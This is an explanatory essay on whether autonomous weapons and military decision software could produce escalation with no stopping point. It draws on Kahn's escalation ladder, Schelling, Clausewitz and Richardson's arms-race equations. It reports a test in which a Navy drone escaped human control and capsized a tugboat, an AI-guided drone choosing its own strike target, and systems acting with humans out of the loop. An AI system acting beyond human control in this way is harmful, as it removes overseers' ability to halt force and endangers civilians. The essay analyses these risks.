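# Infinite escalation: whether autonomous systems could remove the stopping points from a military crisis

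## What does "infinite escalation" mean?

"Infinite escalation" is a loose name for a crisis in which two sides keep responding to each other with more force and nothing in the situation gives either a reason to stop. Autonomous weapons and command software have made the idea more pressing. Human leaders have often ended crises by waiting a day for better information or by deciding that the dispute was not worth a war. A machine that follows a rule does these things only if someone has written them into the rule.

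Suppose two states, A and B, claim the same strait and patrol it with uncrewed boats. A's boats follow a standing rule: if the other side fires on one of them, they fire back somewhat harder, because A's navy believes that a weak reply invites more shooting. B's boats follow the same rule for the same reason. A boat from A fires a warning burst across the bow of a boat from B that has drifted over a boundary line. Software aboard B's boat classes the burst as an attack and shoots out the other boat's engine. A's nearest boats sink B's boat. B's shore battery, under a rule of its own, fires on them, and A's drones hit the battery, where people work. Both navies' systems have behaved as instructed. Each navy's rule looks defensible on its own, but neither includes a condition for stopping, so the fight keeps escalating when both sides follow them.

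The response ratio is the size of a reply divided by the size of the act it answers. In the strait, it is above one on both sides, so the exchange grows. The strait also has no stopping point, meaning a limit, pause or outcome at which both sides would rather hold than take the next step. Infinite escalation is escalation without a stopping point, in which each side's best or automatic reply is always a further step, until means run out or someone outside the exchange halts it. A reply is "best" when leaders weigh their options and find each time that escalating is better than holding, and "automatic" when a system responds without weighing options, as the boats do.

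### Kinds of escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as crossing a significant limit. Sending a second patrol boat is therefore escalation only if at least one side sees it as crossing such a limit. A limit between kinds of conflict that both sides recognise is called a threshold, and the usual example is the first use of a nuclear weapon. Strategists call escalation vertical when the violence becomes more intense, as when A's boats went from warning to sinking, and horizontal when the fight spreads to new places, participants or kinds of target, as when it reached the shore.

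Escalation is deliberate when a state means to raise the stakes. It is inadvertent when a state does something on purpose and the other side unexpectedly takes it as an escalation, and accidental when nobody intended the act at all. The warning burst was inadvertent, but it would have been accidental if a software fault had fired the gun. Such faults do happen. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports a US Navy test in which a drone escaped human control for three minutes and capsized a tugboat. Autonomous systems also make escalation harder to classify. B's boat followed its programmers' general instructions when it shot at the engine, but nobody in B's navy had decided that night to fire. An investigator could therefore call the shot deliberate, inadvertent or accidental, depending on whose intention counts.

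Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. If B could sink half of A's boats in a surprise attack, and expects to lose half of its own by waiting, the crisis is unstable even if B wants peace. The concept concerns the temptation to open fire, so a crisis can be stable in this sense and still have no stopping point once the shooting begins.

### Machines that choose, machines that advise

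An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) gives nearly the same definition, but there has never been general agreement on it. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* cites a 2019 report by the International Committee of the Red Cross that found no clear technical line between automated and autonomous systems. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, does separate autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons. It bans neither and calls for both to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

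Small differences in wording change which weapons count as autonomous. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra et al., December 2025), a white paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, defines them as weapons designed to work without real-time human supervision. A gun that fires by itself while an officer watches, ready to switch it off, is autonomous under the common definition, but under the Belfer Center's it qualifies only if it is designed to work without the officer there. Autonomous weapons also don't have to use artificial intelligence. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) treats weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions as a subset of autonomous weapons. That subset excludes, for example, a ship's defensive gun that fires on incoming missiles by fixed rules.

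A decision-support system advises or informs commanders and uses no force itself. The Belfer Center gives the examples of Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which sift satellite imagery, intercepted communications and drone footage to help find targets. A person still decides whether to use force, but may leave the judgement behind that decision to the software. Hehir, who writes as an advocate of restrictions, stresses automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's recommendations too much.

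People are "in the loop" if a system cannot fire until one of them approves, "on the loop" if it proceeds unless one of them stops it, and "out of the loop" if it acts with nobody in a position to intervene. These labels describe how a system is set up, which can differ from how it works under pressure. An officer who approves a recommendation in two seconds is formally in the loop but has had little time to judge it. If an officer has a veto but the exchange ends before she has read the screen, she is effectively out of the loop.

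Both armies in the Ukraine war were already using AI for the "last mile", steering a drone onto a target that a remote pilot had picked. A strike on 6 July 2026 appears to have gone further. A small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station and that onboard software, once close, picked the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks. The claim comes from Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. Investigators found that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that they carried Jetson Orin modules, minicomputers costing a few hundred dollars that the chip company Nvidia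 sells to students and start-ups. The module was unencrypted, so the investigators could read the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code listing the kinds of target it had learned to recognise. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins, but this does not establish what they did in flight. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a digest of Kramer's article by the independent Russian news outlet, notes that the article shows wreckage from other drones but none from the one that killed the three civilians. The evidence for autonomy is good, but it is circumstantial and comes from one side in the war.

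It may not be the first such case either. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Kramer that it would be the first documented instance of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The words "Russian" and "civilians" are both needed, because Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a Ukrainian manufacturer's statement that ten autonomous quadcopters, sent towards the front near Bakhmut in a test two years earlier, killed two Russian soldiers. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) describes the Zaporizhzhia deaths as having happened "without a human in the loop", which is true only of the last choice. Software chose the tank after people had chosen the city and the station. The drone's task also didn't involve responding to an enemy's move, which is the decision that the two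 navies in the strait have handed over.

### The phrase and its neighbours

Infinite escalation is not an established term, and it has no identifiable originator. Specialists tend to claim something weaker. The Belfer Center white paper warns of "unpredictable escalation trajectories" and "volatile escalation", on the grounds that autonomous weapons cut the time between detecting a target and firing on it from minutes to seconds, and that software working from incomplete data may recommend a premature or excessive response. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* uses the phrase "unanticipated escalation". Horowitz (2026), in the Texas National Security Review, uses "escalation at machine speed". He tentatively expects nuclear-armed states to take more dangerous risks with AI the less they trust their second-strike forces, the weapons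 meant to survive an attack and retaliate. All of these phrases concern how escalation begins or how fast it runs, and a crisis that fits them could still stop after a few exchanges.

Infinite escalation differs from two better-known terms, "flash war" and "escalation spiral". A flash war is a conflict that interacting automated systems start or widen faster than people can intervene. It is defined by its speed, and it could be over within a minute if one side's rules call for a retreat. Infinite escalation could unfold over months, with a committee approving every step. An escalation spiral is a series of moves in which each reply provokes the next. Many spirals end because one party decides to stop, but infinite escalation is a spiral that nothing inside it would end.

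An arms race is a competition to acquire weapons, and it can happen without anyone firing a shot. In the essay *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie say that one is under way in AI itself. They imagine leaders who put speed and secrecy ahead of safety because they fear that "there is no such thing as second place". A race like that might fill both navies with badly tested boats. It would make the clash in the strait more likely, but it would be separate from the clash itself.

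### Three readings of "infinite"

"Infinite" can mean at least three things here: that the exchange has no last move, that force has no upper limit, and that no one can halt the exchange.

A crisis has no last move if, whatever one side does, the other can take a further step and has a reason, or a rule, to take it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario of this kind. States replace soldiers with vast drone fleets and hard-code their red lines into them. One boundary violation triggers an automated response, which violates a deeper boundary, and the cascade continues into a global war that kills almost everyone. The scenario requires each programmed reply to cross the other side's next line. If the lines are far enough apart, a reply doesn't reach the next one and the cascade stops at the second step. The spacing of real red lines depends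 on the particular states and their rules, and can't be inferred from automation alone.

Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie use chess to raise a similar worry, writing that a program never taught the rules for ending a game could play "to the very last pawn". They reason that the side which first finds the pain of battle intolerable usually loses, that awareness of one's own weakness has bred restraint, and that a machine feels no pain. They ask what, then, "would conclude the conflicts it wages". *Machines Don't Blink* (Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, 2021) had expressed the idea in its title three years earlier, since a contest of nerves ends when somebody blinks. The argument from pain is weaker than it looks, because a designer can give a program a rule for quitting as well as a rule for firing. But the quitting rule is hard to choose in advance, when nobody knows what the crisis will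 be about or what the other side's software will do.

Force without an upper limit is literally impossible, because arsenals are finite and rapid growth only exhausts them sooner. Suppose that A and B hold 500 missiles each, that A opens with one, and that every reply is double the salvo before it. After nine salvos A has fired 341 missiles and B 170. B's next reply would take 512, but it has only 330 left. When the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz argued that war tends towards extremes, he meant war in the abstract, where supplies never run out. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie write of machines that can kill "with limitless impact", but add that the bounds of the destruction will depend on will and restraint, human and machine. Theirs is a looser claim, that there is no ceiling either side would respect. That is a reasonable fear, but it restates the idea that there is no last move.

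Finite arsenals also limit the claim that escalation has no last move. Real forces have a limited number of missiles and boats and can't use a fraction of one, so no exchange between them can contain infinitely many upward steps. The claim has to be about choice, meaning that neither side, nor the software acting for it, would choose to stop escalating before it ran out of weapons. That can be true, and it is alarming enough, because two states with large nuclear arsenals could keep escalating well past the point where there was anything left to win.

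The remaining claim is that no one can halt the exchange. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, describes a possible tipping point at which combat becomes too fast for people to respond. "How do you end a war that's happening at superhuman speeds?" he asks, and he admits that there are no good answers. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* argues that the more military decisions armed forces automate, the harder it becomes for anyone to intervene and prevent escalation.

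Control in a crisis has long been imperfect, and states have sometimes exploited this. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote of the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which, as War on the Rocks explains, nuclear-armed states use the risk of uncontrolled escalation to make an opponent back down first. The threat works only if someone on the other side can become frightened and back down. If software controls both sides and no person can intervene in time, the risk of escalation remains but can no longer frighten anyone into stopping.

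Whether a crisis has a last move and whether people can control it are separate questions. Two presidents who each expect to lose office by backing down may have full command of their boats and still find no step at which holding looks better than going on. Two programs with response ratios below one would trade smaller and smaller blows until they fell quiet, even if nobody could have stopped them sooner. These problems need different remedies. When there is no last move, the parties need a limit that both would accept, and when no one can halt the exchange, they need time or a switch that works. Cold War strategists focused mostly on limits. According to Prospect, Herman Kahn drew up his 44-rung escalation ladder in 1965 precisely to dispel the idea that escalation is an unstoppable rush to disaster.

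## How does the escalation ladder explain where a conflict stops?

Herman Kahn, a physicist who became one of the best-known American nuclear strategists, pictured conflict as a ladder whose rungs are acts of rising severity. He published a 16-rung version in 1962 and a 44-rung version in *On Escalation* (1965). *Concepts and Models of Escalation* (Davis and Stan, 1984) prints the two side by side. The longer ladder has seven groups of rungs, with a threshold between each group and the next.

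| Group | Rungs | Examples | Threshold above the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis manoeuvring | 1–3 | Diplomatic gestures; solemn declarations | Don't rock the boat |
| Traditional crises | 4–9 | Show of force; dramatic military confrontations | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| Intense crises | 10–20 | Large conventional war; nuclear "ultimatums" | No nuclear use |
| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | Local nuclear war | Central sanctuary |
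| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | Demonstration attack on the enemy's interior; reciprocal reprisals | Central war |
| Military central wars | 32–38 | Formal declaration of "general" war; attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces | City targeting |
| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | Trading city for city; spasm or insensate war | None |

"Central" refers to the homelands of the two superpowers, so the line around them is called the "central sanctuary" threshold. An "exemplary" attack is one a state carries out mainly to make a point.

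*Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, a page on the hobby site Baloogan Campaign Wiki, reproduces what appears to be Kahn's short description of each rung. At rung 9, the two sides meet in a direct military confrontation that looks like a test of nerves. At rung 12, they fight a conventional war with heavy casualties but hold back their nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. At rung 26, one side explodes a nuclear weapon over an empty desert or a remote mountaintop inside the other's territory.

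On rung 15, "barely nuclear war", a nuclear weapon goes off by accident, or one side uses one and pretends it was an accident. Kahn still put this rung below the "no nuclear use" threshold because he presumed that both governments would accept the explosion as an accident or a limited episode. His threshold therefore depends on both whether a nuclear explosion has occurred and how governments interpret it.

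Rung 31, "reciprocal reprisals", comes closest to an exchange that never ends. Each side answers the other's attack with a similar one, in what Kahn called a war of "almost pure resolve". The response ratio is about one, so the attacks don't get larger, but nothing in the pattern makes them stop.

At rung 44, the top of the ladder, a nation fires everything it has with the aim of maximum destruction, according to a 1965 review in The Harvard Crimson. Kahn called this "spasm or insensate war". In his description, quoted in The New York Review of Books, "All the buttons are pressed" and the decision-makers go home, "if they still have homes". A war that reached rung 44 would end only because the arsenals were empty, so the rung is not a stopping point.

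Kahn presented the ladder as a "methodological device" rather than a forecast, in a passage included in a collection of his writings from the Hudson Institute, the think tank he co-founded. He added that many paths lead from a low-level crisis to all-out war and that nobody is bound to follow any of them. He also compared escalation to taking a lift in a department store with seven floors, where leaders choose among the options on one floor before deciding whether to ride to the next.

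### What is supposed to halt the climb

A list of rungs doesn't explain why anyone would stay on one. Davis and Stan point out that Kahn's diagram leaves out both the parties' intentions and any mechanism for moving between rungs. The explanation has to come from the arguments that Kahn and others made to accompany the diagram.

Alain Enthoven, a Pentagon official, compared the threshold between conventional and nuclear war to a "firebreak", a gap that both combatants can see and agree on. Kahn thought that no other threshold in war was so clear, so easy to define or so strongly backed by custom and emotion. But he wrote that two or three uses of nuclear weapons would weaken it badly, and that uncontrolled escalation was more likely to follow the second, third or a later use than the first. He advised states to preserve whatever thresholds they had, since they could seldom restore one after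 breaking it.

Fear of the opponent's response can also stop a conflict from escalating. Kahn observed that in a limited war either side could usually win by trying harder, provided that the other did not do the same. He believed that each side held back mainly because it feared that its opponent would react, or overreact, and much less because of the burden of the extra effort. If a government becomes convinced that its opponent will not respond, it loses this fear, even if it is wrong.

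Kahn also assumed that leaders would have time to think and bargain, since on his ladder someone must decide before each step. Americans had come to expect this too. When he asked audiences around 1965 how President Johnson would respond if a Soviet attack destroyed New York, the overwhelming majority said that he should use the Hot Line, the direct link between Washington and Moscow. Kahn thought that five years earlier most would have chosen a massive reply without any call. But he recognised that nuclear weapons had removed an old source of delay. A government preparing for a large conventional war must go through the slow and painful process of mobilising its people and industry. Nuclear war requires no such effort, so the remaining restraints are, in his words, "chiefly intellectual, ethical, or doctrinal". Bargaining is also harder than fighting in that an agreement usually requires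 both sides, while a single aggressive state can start a quarrel.

The last thing that can stop escalation is escalation dominance. Kahn defined it, as Prospect quotes him, as a capacity that gives one side "marked advantages in a given region of the escalation ladder". In a book published in 1984, after his death, he went further, arguing that the United States should be strong enough that Soviet leaders would always prefer conciliation to further escalation. If B is losing on the present rung and expects to lose on every higher one, B has no military reason to climb.

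An advantage on one stretch of the ladder gives the weaker side a motive to escalate beyond it. Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022), summarising Kahn's theory, notes that continued escalation is especially likely when a state is at a disadvantage at the current level or faces a threat to its existence. The stronger side's dominance therefore has to extend to the top of the ladder, or the weaker side will climb to the level where that dominance ends.

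RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the US military, examined the record of escalation dominance in *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008). The Air Force commissioned the study after a 2004 war game escalated out of control and surprised both the players and the people running it. *Dangerous Thresholds* found that escalation dominance is hard to achieve against a committed adversary, even for a much stronger side. More often, attempts to impose it led the opponent to escalate in turn, or to drag out the conflict while it looked for an advantage of its own. The method works best against a weak state without nuclear weapons, where runaway escalation matters least. The study also found that American and Chinese military doctrine each seemed to assume that its own side would suppress the other's escalation by dominating the conflict, and at least one of those assumptions must be wrong.

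### Cuba, October 1962

Kahn's confidence in gradual escalation came partly from the Cuban missile crisis, which suggested that leaders could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step. In 1960, according to Prospect, he still wrote as though escalation would probably be uncontrollable. Most of the main events of the crisis fit a rung on his ladder, though matching them takes some judgement because the rungs are loosely labelled.

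In September 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive missiles in Cuba, the kind of solemn declaration Kahn put on rung 3. On 16 October Kennedy learned that an American U-2 spy plane had photographed missile sites there. For six days he secretly discussed what to do with his advisers, several of whom wanted to bomb the sites. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine", and said that the United States would answer any missile launched from Cuba with full retaliation against the Soviet Union. The speech hardened positions (rung 4), but its threat resembles the nuclear ultimatum of rung 16. American troops were meanwhile gathering in the south-eastern United States (rung 6).

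The blockade took effect on 24 October, and Soviet ships carrying weapons stopped or turned back before reaching the line. This was a dramatic military confrontation, rung 9 on Kahn's ladder. The American bomber force went to the second-highest level of alert, close to Kahn's "super-ready status" at rung 11.

The most dangerous day was 27 October. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without permission from Moscow and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. American sailors dropped practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine to make it surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Accounts differ on how close the captain came to firing it. If he had fired it, the crisis would have jumped to "barely nuclear war", or past it if Washington had believed that Moscow had given the order.

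Kennedy's advisers had agreed a few days earlier that if the Soviets shot down a plane, the United States would bomb the missile battery responsible. Kennedy decided to wait. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey.

Several of Kahn's brakes worked in this crisis. Kennedy had almost a week to think before he acted in public, and the blockade gave Khrushchev time as well, because ships take days to cross an ocean. Both leaders were afraid of what the other might do next. The role of escalation dominance is harder to judge. The United States was much stronger in the Caribbean and had far more nuclear weapons. Historians still disagree about how much that mattered, but a side that relied on superiority alone would not have needed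 to trade away its missiles in Turkey. The decision about the missile battery bears most directly on infinite escalation, because the next step would have followed under an agreed rule if the man in charge had not overruled it.

The events also didn't follow the ladder's order. Kennedy made something like a rung 16 threat before the confrontation at sea. The killing of Anderson resembled the harassing violence of rung 8, but it came when the bombers were already on rung 11.

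### Schelling's limits and Schelling's slope

Schelling, who had been Kahn's colleague at RAND, explained restraint differently. Enemies at war can rarely meet to negotiate limits, so in his account they settle on lines that each expects the other to notice, such as a river, a border or the difference between using no poison gas and using some. Both sides can understand "no gas" without discussion, whereas "some gas" would leave them to argue about how much and where. A line can work even if it is unfair or makes no military sense, as long as it is conspicuous enough that each side expects the other to stop there too.

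*Reconstructing the Ladder*, a prize-winning student essay by Lo, Ng and Lo in the online journal The Strategy Bridge, describes two Asian conflicts in which limits held despite severe violence. In the Korean War, China kept its planes from joining its troops south of the 38th parallel, even while American air attacks were inflicting immense losses on those troops. On the disputed Himalayan border between China and India, agreements since 1996 have restricted firearms, and soldiers have fought unarmed or with improvised weapons, sometimes stones. A brawl there in June 2020 killed 20 Indian soldiers and, by Beijing's count, four Chinese. The violence was far worse than either government was used to, but neither side opened fire.

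If Schelling is right, a red line can't stop an opponent who doesn't know where it is. *Dangerous Thresholds* makes much the same point, advising the United States to say which acts it would regard as seriously escalatory, because thresholds are subjective and sometimes shift during a conflict. It gives the example of the 1991 Gulf War, when the United States warned Saddam Hussein that using chemical weapons would cross a line and bring punishment.

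Limits explain how a crisis might stop, but Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" relies on the possibility that it won't. A sane leader can't credibly promise to start a nuclear war over a minor dispute, but can credibly raise the risk of one. To illustrate this, Schelling preferred a slope to a ladder. *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), quoted in Prospect, describes two rivals roped together on a curved slope that gets steeper towards a chasm. Neither knows exactly where the footing gives way, and either can frighten the other by moving a little further down.

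Suppose, for illustration, the first step down carries a 1 per cent chance of a fatal slip and each further step doubles the chance, to 2, 4, 8 and 16 per cent. After five steps, the chance that the two climbers have fallen is about 28 per cent. Neither chose to fall, and at each step it may have seemed reasonable to expect the other to give in first. Uncontrolled escalation is part of the theory, because the threat would frighten no one without a real danger of slipping. The events of 27 October fit this picture better than the ladder, since neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev ordered anyone to shoot down Anderson's plane.

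Strategists of the time took the danger seriously but gave it little of their attention. Kahn (1963), in *A Paradigm for the 1965-1975 Strategic Debate*, reported more or less formal polls in which American analysts ranked the ways a thermonuclear war might start. "Inadvertent war" during a very tense crisis came first. (Kahn used the term for wars that begin by accident, which is closer to what strategists now call accidental escalation.) A calculated Soviet attack in normal times came fifth out of six, yet Kahn estimated that it had received about 90 per cent of professional attention in the 1950s. Two years later, in *On Escalation*, he judged that nations were unlikely to reach annihilation by accident but might choose to climb to it.

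Schelling's slope still does not describe infinite escalation, because either climber can step back up at any time before they fall. Theorists have used formal models to examine whether there are contests in which neither side would back down.

### Other people's ladders

The most serious objection to Kahn's ladder is that the two sides may understand escalation differently. Davis and Stan complained that the ladder was "insidiously" Western because it encouraged readers to imagine careful movement up and down, with a possible halt at every rung. Their colleague Benjamin Lambeth had found other themes in Soviet military writing, including the advantage of striking first and the folly of restraint. A small nuclear strike that Washington meant as a warning might have looked to Moscow like the start of a general war. The historian Beatrice Heuser told Prospect that it is "very questionable"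 to assume that an opponent will read such signals correctly. Kevin Tebbit, a former head of the civil service at Britain's Ministry of Defence, recalled that he and his colleagues mocked the ladder as "99 steps to Armageddon", partly because Britain and France lacked the weapons to go through its stages.

However, doctrine can exaggerate the difference. Davis and Stan expected Soviet leaders to behave more cautiously than their manuals suggested, and to use some of the limited measures that those manuals deplored, unless they felt highly threatened. Kahn also recognized the difference. He admitted in 1962 to the "besetting sin" of treating the Soviets as if they thought like American analysts, and he later sketched a separate Soviet ladder.

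Lo and colleagues add that states build and remove rungs. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration removed much of the middle of the American ladder by spending less on conventional forces and threatening to answer attacks with nuclear weapons. Kennedy's administration restored it by buying new forces. Rungs can also disappear through neglect. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, which established the limited strike on a nuclear site as a recognisable step. Their 2022 essay argued that a similar strike on Iran was no longer credible because its facilities were buried and dispersed. That judgment proved premature in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed those facilities.

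India and Pakistan show how rivals competing for an advantage can remove stopping points from the escalation ladder. After terrorists linked to Pakistan attacked India's parliament in 2001, the Indian army took so long to mobilise that Pakistan had time to prepare and foreign governments had time to intervene. The delay helped to prevent a war, but Indian planners regarded it as a failure. They developed a doctrine called Cold Start, for quick, limited strikes that would be too small to justify a nuclear reply. In 2011 Pakistan tested a short-range nuclear missile, the Nasr, which many observers saw as an attempt to extend the nuclear threat to those small strikes. Lo and colleagues warn that when rivals try to outflank each other in this way, no clear stopping place would satisfy both. Each government wanted a better option in the next crisis, but together they left fewer steps between a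 border raid and nuclear use.

### Skipped rungs and sideways moves

A ladder also suggests that people climb one rung at a time, but a government that expects to lose its missiles in an enemy strike may see no reason to try the intermediate steps first. Davis and Stan objected that the ladder doesn't show a war's pace. It also doesn't distinguish between reaching a rung on the way up and returning to it on the way down. A conventional war in Europe just after a nuclear exchange would differ from one that no exchange had preceded, though both would occupy the same rung.

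Conflicts can also spread from one theatre to another. Davis and Stan were writing decision rules for a computerised war game and needed to represent a war in several places at once, so they replaced the ladder with a grid. Its columns were theatres such as Europe, the high seas and space, and its rows were levels of conflict. In one of their examples, which no single rung could describe, nuclear weapons are in use on the battlefields of Europe and south-west Asia and at sea, chemical weapons in south-west Asia alone, and only conventional weapons in space. American strategists from the Reagan administration onwards hoped to escalate in one theatre while holding steady in another. Lo and colleagues doubt that rivals can keep their disputes so separate, citing China's refusal in 2021 to treat climate cooperation with the United States apart from the rest of the relationship.

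A more recent RAND study, *Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), abandons the single scale. It reviews six historical cases, including Cuba, along with Chinese and Russian thinking, and lists 15 questions for officials to ask about a proposed action. These include whether the action goes beyond a proportionate reply, threatens the rival's leadership or command systems, or suggests that the United States has become less willing to compromise. The study concludes that escalatory risk depends heavily on perception, does not rise in a straight line, and can't be reduced to one number. Its framework is a better guide than the ladder to how a particular act might look to the other side. However, it is designed to assess American options one at a time and, by its own account, makes no predictions, so it can't show where an exchange of many moves would end.

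Defenders can fairly reply that Kahn anticipated much of this criticism. His rung 13, "large compound escalation", means retaliating in a different theatre, and he wrote of conflicts that "erupt" past the intervening rungs. Lo and colleagues still recommend his ladder as a template that analysts can adapt to each rivalry, and Davis and Stan return to something like it later in their own method. Peter Scoblic, who has written on American nuclear policy, told Prospect that the ladder was useful for countering panicky online reactions to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It can show people who believe that any clash leads straight to Armageddon how many choices lie in between.

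That defends the ladder well as a list of choices, but it gives less support to the belief that leaders would stop partway up. *War's Logic* (2021), a history of American strategic thought, judges that Kahn argued "largely in vain" that escalation was a bargaining process with steps along its path. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy, objects that Cold War writing of this kind relied on rational choice, which might be scarce once someone had crossed the nuclear threshold. Historians can study why many crises and wars stopped on the lower rungs, but no nuclear-armed states have ever fired nuclear weapons at each other, so Kahn had only scenarios for the 24 rungs above "no nuclear use".

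## Can escalation go on without a stopping point, in theory?

With no nuclear exchanges to study, theorists have reasoned about simplified conflicts. The oldest of their arguments, in Clausewitz's *On War*, predates nuclear weapons by more than a century. Clausewitz compared war to two wrestlers, each trying to throw the other, and described three ways in which the two sides push each other to escalate. First, a side that uses force without restraint gains an advantage over one that holds back, so neither can safely hold back. Second, each side remains in danger until it has disarmed the other, so neither can safely settle for a smaller aim. Third, each side adjusts its effort to the other's strength and determination while the other does the same. Clausewitz concluded that the mind, reasoning in the abstract, "cannot stop short of an extreme".

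In that abstract war, more force is always the best reply, so escalation is infinite. But he thought a real war would match it only under conditions that never hold. The war would have to break out suddenly, with no connection to the two states' earlier dealings. A single blow, or several at once, would have to decide it. And the result would have to be so complete that nobody's expectations about the peace affected the fighting.

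In practice, states have dealt with each other before, and each judges its opponent by what it has learned rather than by what a perfectly ruthless enemy would do. They can't bring all their troops, fortresses and allies into action at once, so they keep something back for a second attempt. The loser often expects to recover later by political means. Clausewitz also noticed that when one side does less than it could, the other has a reason to do less too.

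He was more puzzled that armies in many wars spent most of their time doing nothing. If waiting helps one side, it should hurt the other, which then has a reason to attack at once, so the fighting should never let up. His main explanation was that defending is easier than attacking, so a side with poor prospects may still do better to wait behind its defences than to attack today. Commanders also know little about the enemy and tend to overestimate its strength. Friction and inertia slow everything down too, so war comes in bursts instead of all at once. Pauses weaken the sense of danger and leave time to repair mistakes. Without them, he wrote, everything would again move towards the extreme.

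Political purpose is the best-known restraint Clausewitz described. The less a state demands, the less its opponent will resist, and the more readily the state will drop the demand. He allowed for exceptions, since two peoples can be so hostile that a minor quarrel produces "a perfect explosion".

Some of these restraints held in Napoleon's time but no longer do. A state with long-range missiles can use most of its force in an afternoon, and it can't safely wait on the defensive because it has no reliable defence against a large nuclear attack. Political purpose has remained a stronger restraint. In the Cuban missile crisis, neither leader wanted to keep his missiles in place enough to fight a nuclear war over them.

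### An arms race in two equations

Clausewitz gave no way to tell how strong the restraints must be. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and pacifist, did so for arms races, with two equations that he developed in the first half of the twentieth century:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is the quantity of A's arms, y is the quantity of B's, and the left-hand sides are their rates of change. The term ky is A's reaction to B's arms, so a larger k means A builds faster for each weapon B has. The term −ax represents how A's own arms slow its buildup, because they cost money and the public tires of paying for them. The constant g stands for grievance or ambition, which would lead A to build weapons even if B had none. The constants l, b and h are B's counterparts to k, a and g.

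If we ignore the grievances and hold B's arms constant, A builds until the drag cancels the reaction, which happens when ax = ky. A then has k/a times as many arms as B. B responds to A's new level by moving towards l/b times that, so one full round multiplies B's original arms by (k/a) × (l/b), or kl/ab. The race settles if kl is less than ab, because each round then has a smaller effect than the one before. If kl is greater than ab, the effects grow with every round, and nothing in the equations halts the growth.

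Solving the equations exactly gives the same test. The distance from the balance point changes as a sum of terms of the form e^(λt), where λ satisfies λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. The two values of λ multiply to ab − kl. When kl exceeds ab, that product is negative, so one value is positive and its term grows forever. When kl is below ab, both values are negative and both terms shrink towards zero.

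If k = l = 1, a = b = 2 and g = h = 1, the arms levels stop changing when y − 2x + 1 = 0 and x − 2y + 1 = 0, which gives x = y = 1. Two states that start with no arms build up to that level, and two that start at 10 come down to it. If instead k = l = 2 and a = b = 1, while g and h stay at 1, the equations balance only at x = y = −1, and no state can have negative arms. Both sides' arms therefore grow without limit, even from zero.

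| Time | Arms of each side when k = l = 1, a = b = 2 | Arms of each side when k = l = 2, a = b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 19 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 147 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 22,025 |

Because the test depends on a product, a single calm state can prevent a runaway race. If k rises to 3 in the case that settles and the other values stay the same, A overreacts, but 3 × 1 is still less than 2 × 2, so the race levels off with A at 5 and B at 3.

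The condition kl > ab does not always lead to growth, either. If the two states feel goodwill, g and h are negative. With k = l = 2, a = b = 1 and g = h = −1, the equations balance at x = y = 1, but this balance is unstable. If both states start at 0.9, they disarm completely, while if both start at 1.1, they arm without limit.

Richardson found that the military spending of Europe's rival alliances before 1914 grew much as his equations predict, though he had only a few years of figures. The equations fit a crisis less well. Cost and weariness take months or years to build up, so in a fight that lasts hours, a and b would have to stand for something else, such as fear or an order to hold fire. Leaders can also change how they react, as Kennedy did when he held back the agreed air strike in Cuba. Richardson knew this and said that his equations described what people would do if they did not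 stop to think. This seriously limits their use for modelling presidents, but matters much less for boats that follow a standing rule.

### Speed and the response ratio

Suppose the boats of A and B take turns firing, and each reply is 1.2 times the size of the attack it answers. After n replies, the force has grown by a factor of 1.2 to the power n, which first exceeds 1,000 at the 38th reply. At one reply a day, this takes 38 days, which leaves time for cabinets to meet, mediators to step in and leaders to reconsider, but at one reply every ten seconds it takes about six minutes.

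With a response ratio of 0.8, the 38th reply is about one five-thousandth the size of the opening blow, whether it comes after 38 days or after six minutes. All the blows add up to less than five times the first, however long the exchange continues. The ratio therefore determines whether the blows grow without limit, while speed affects only how soon they become large.

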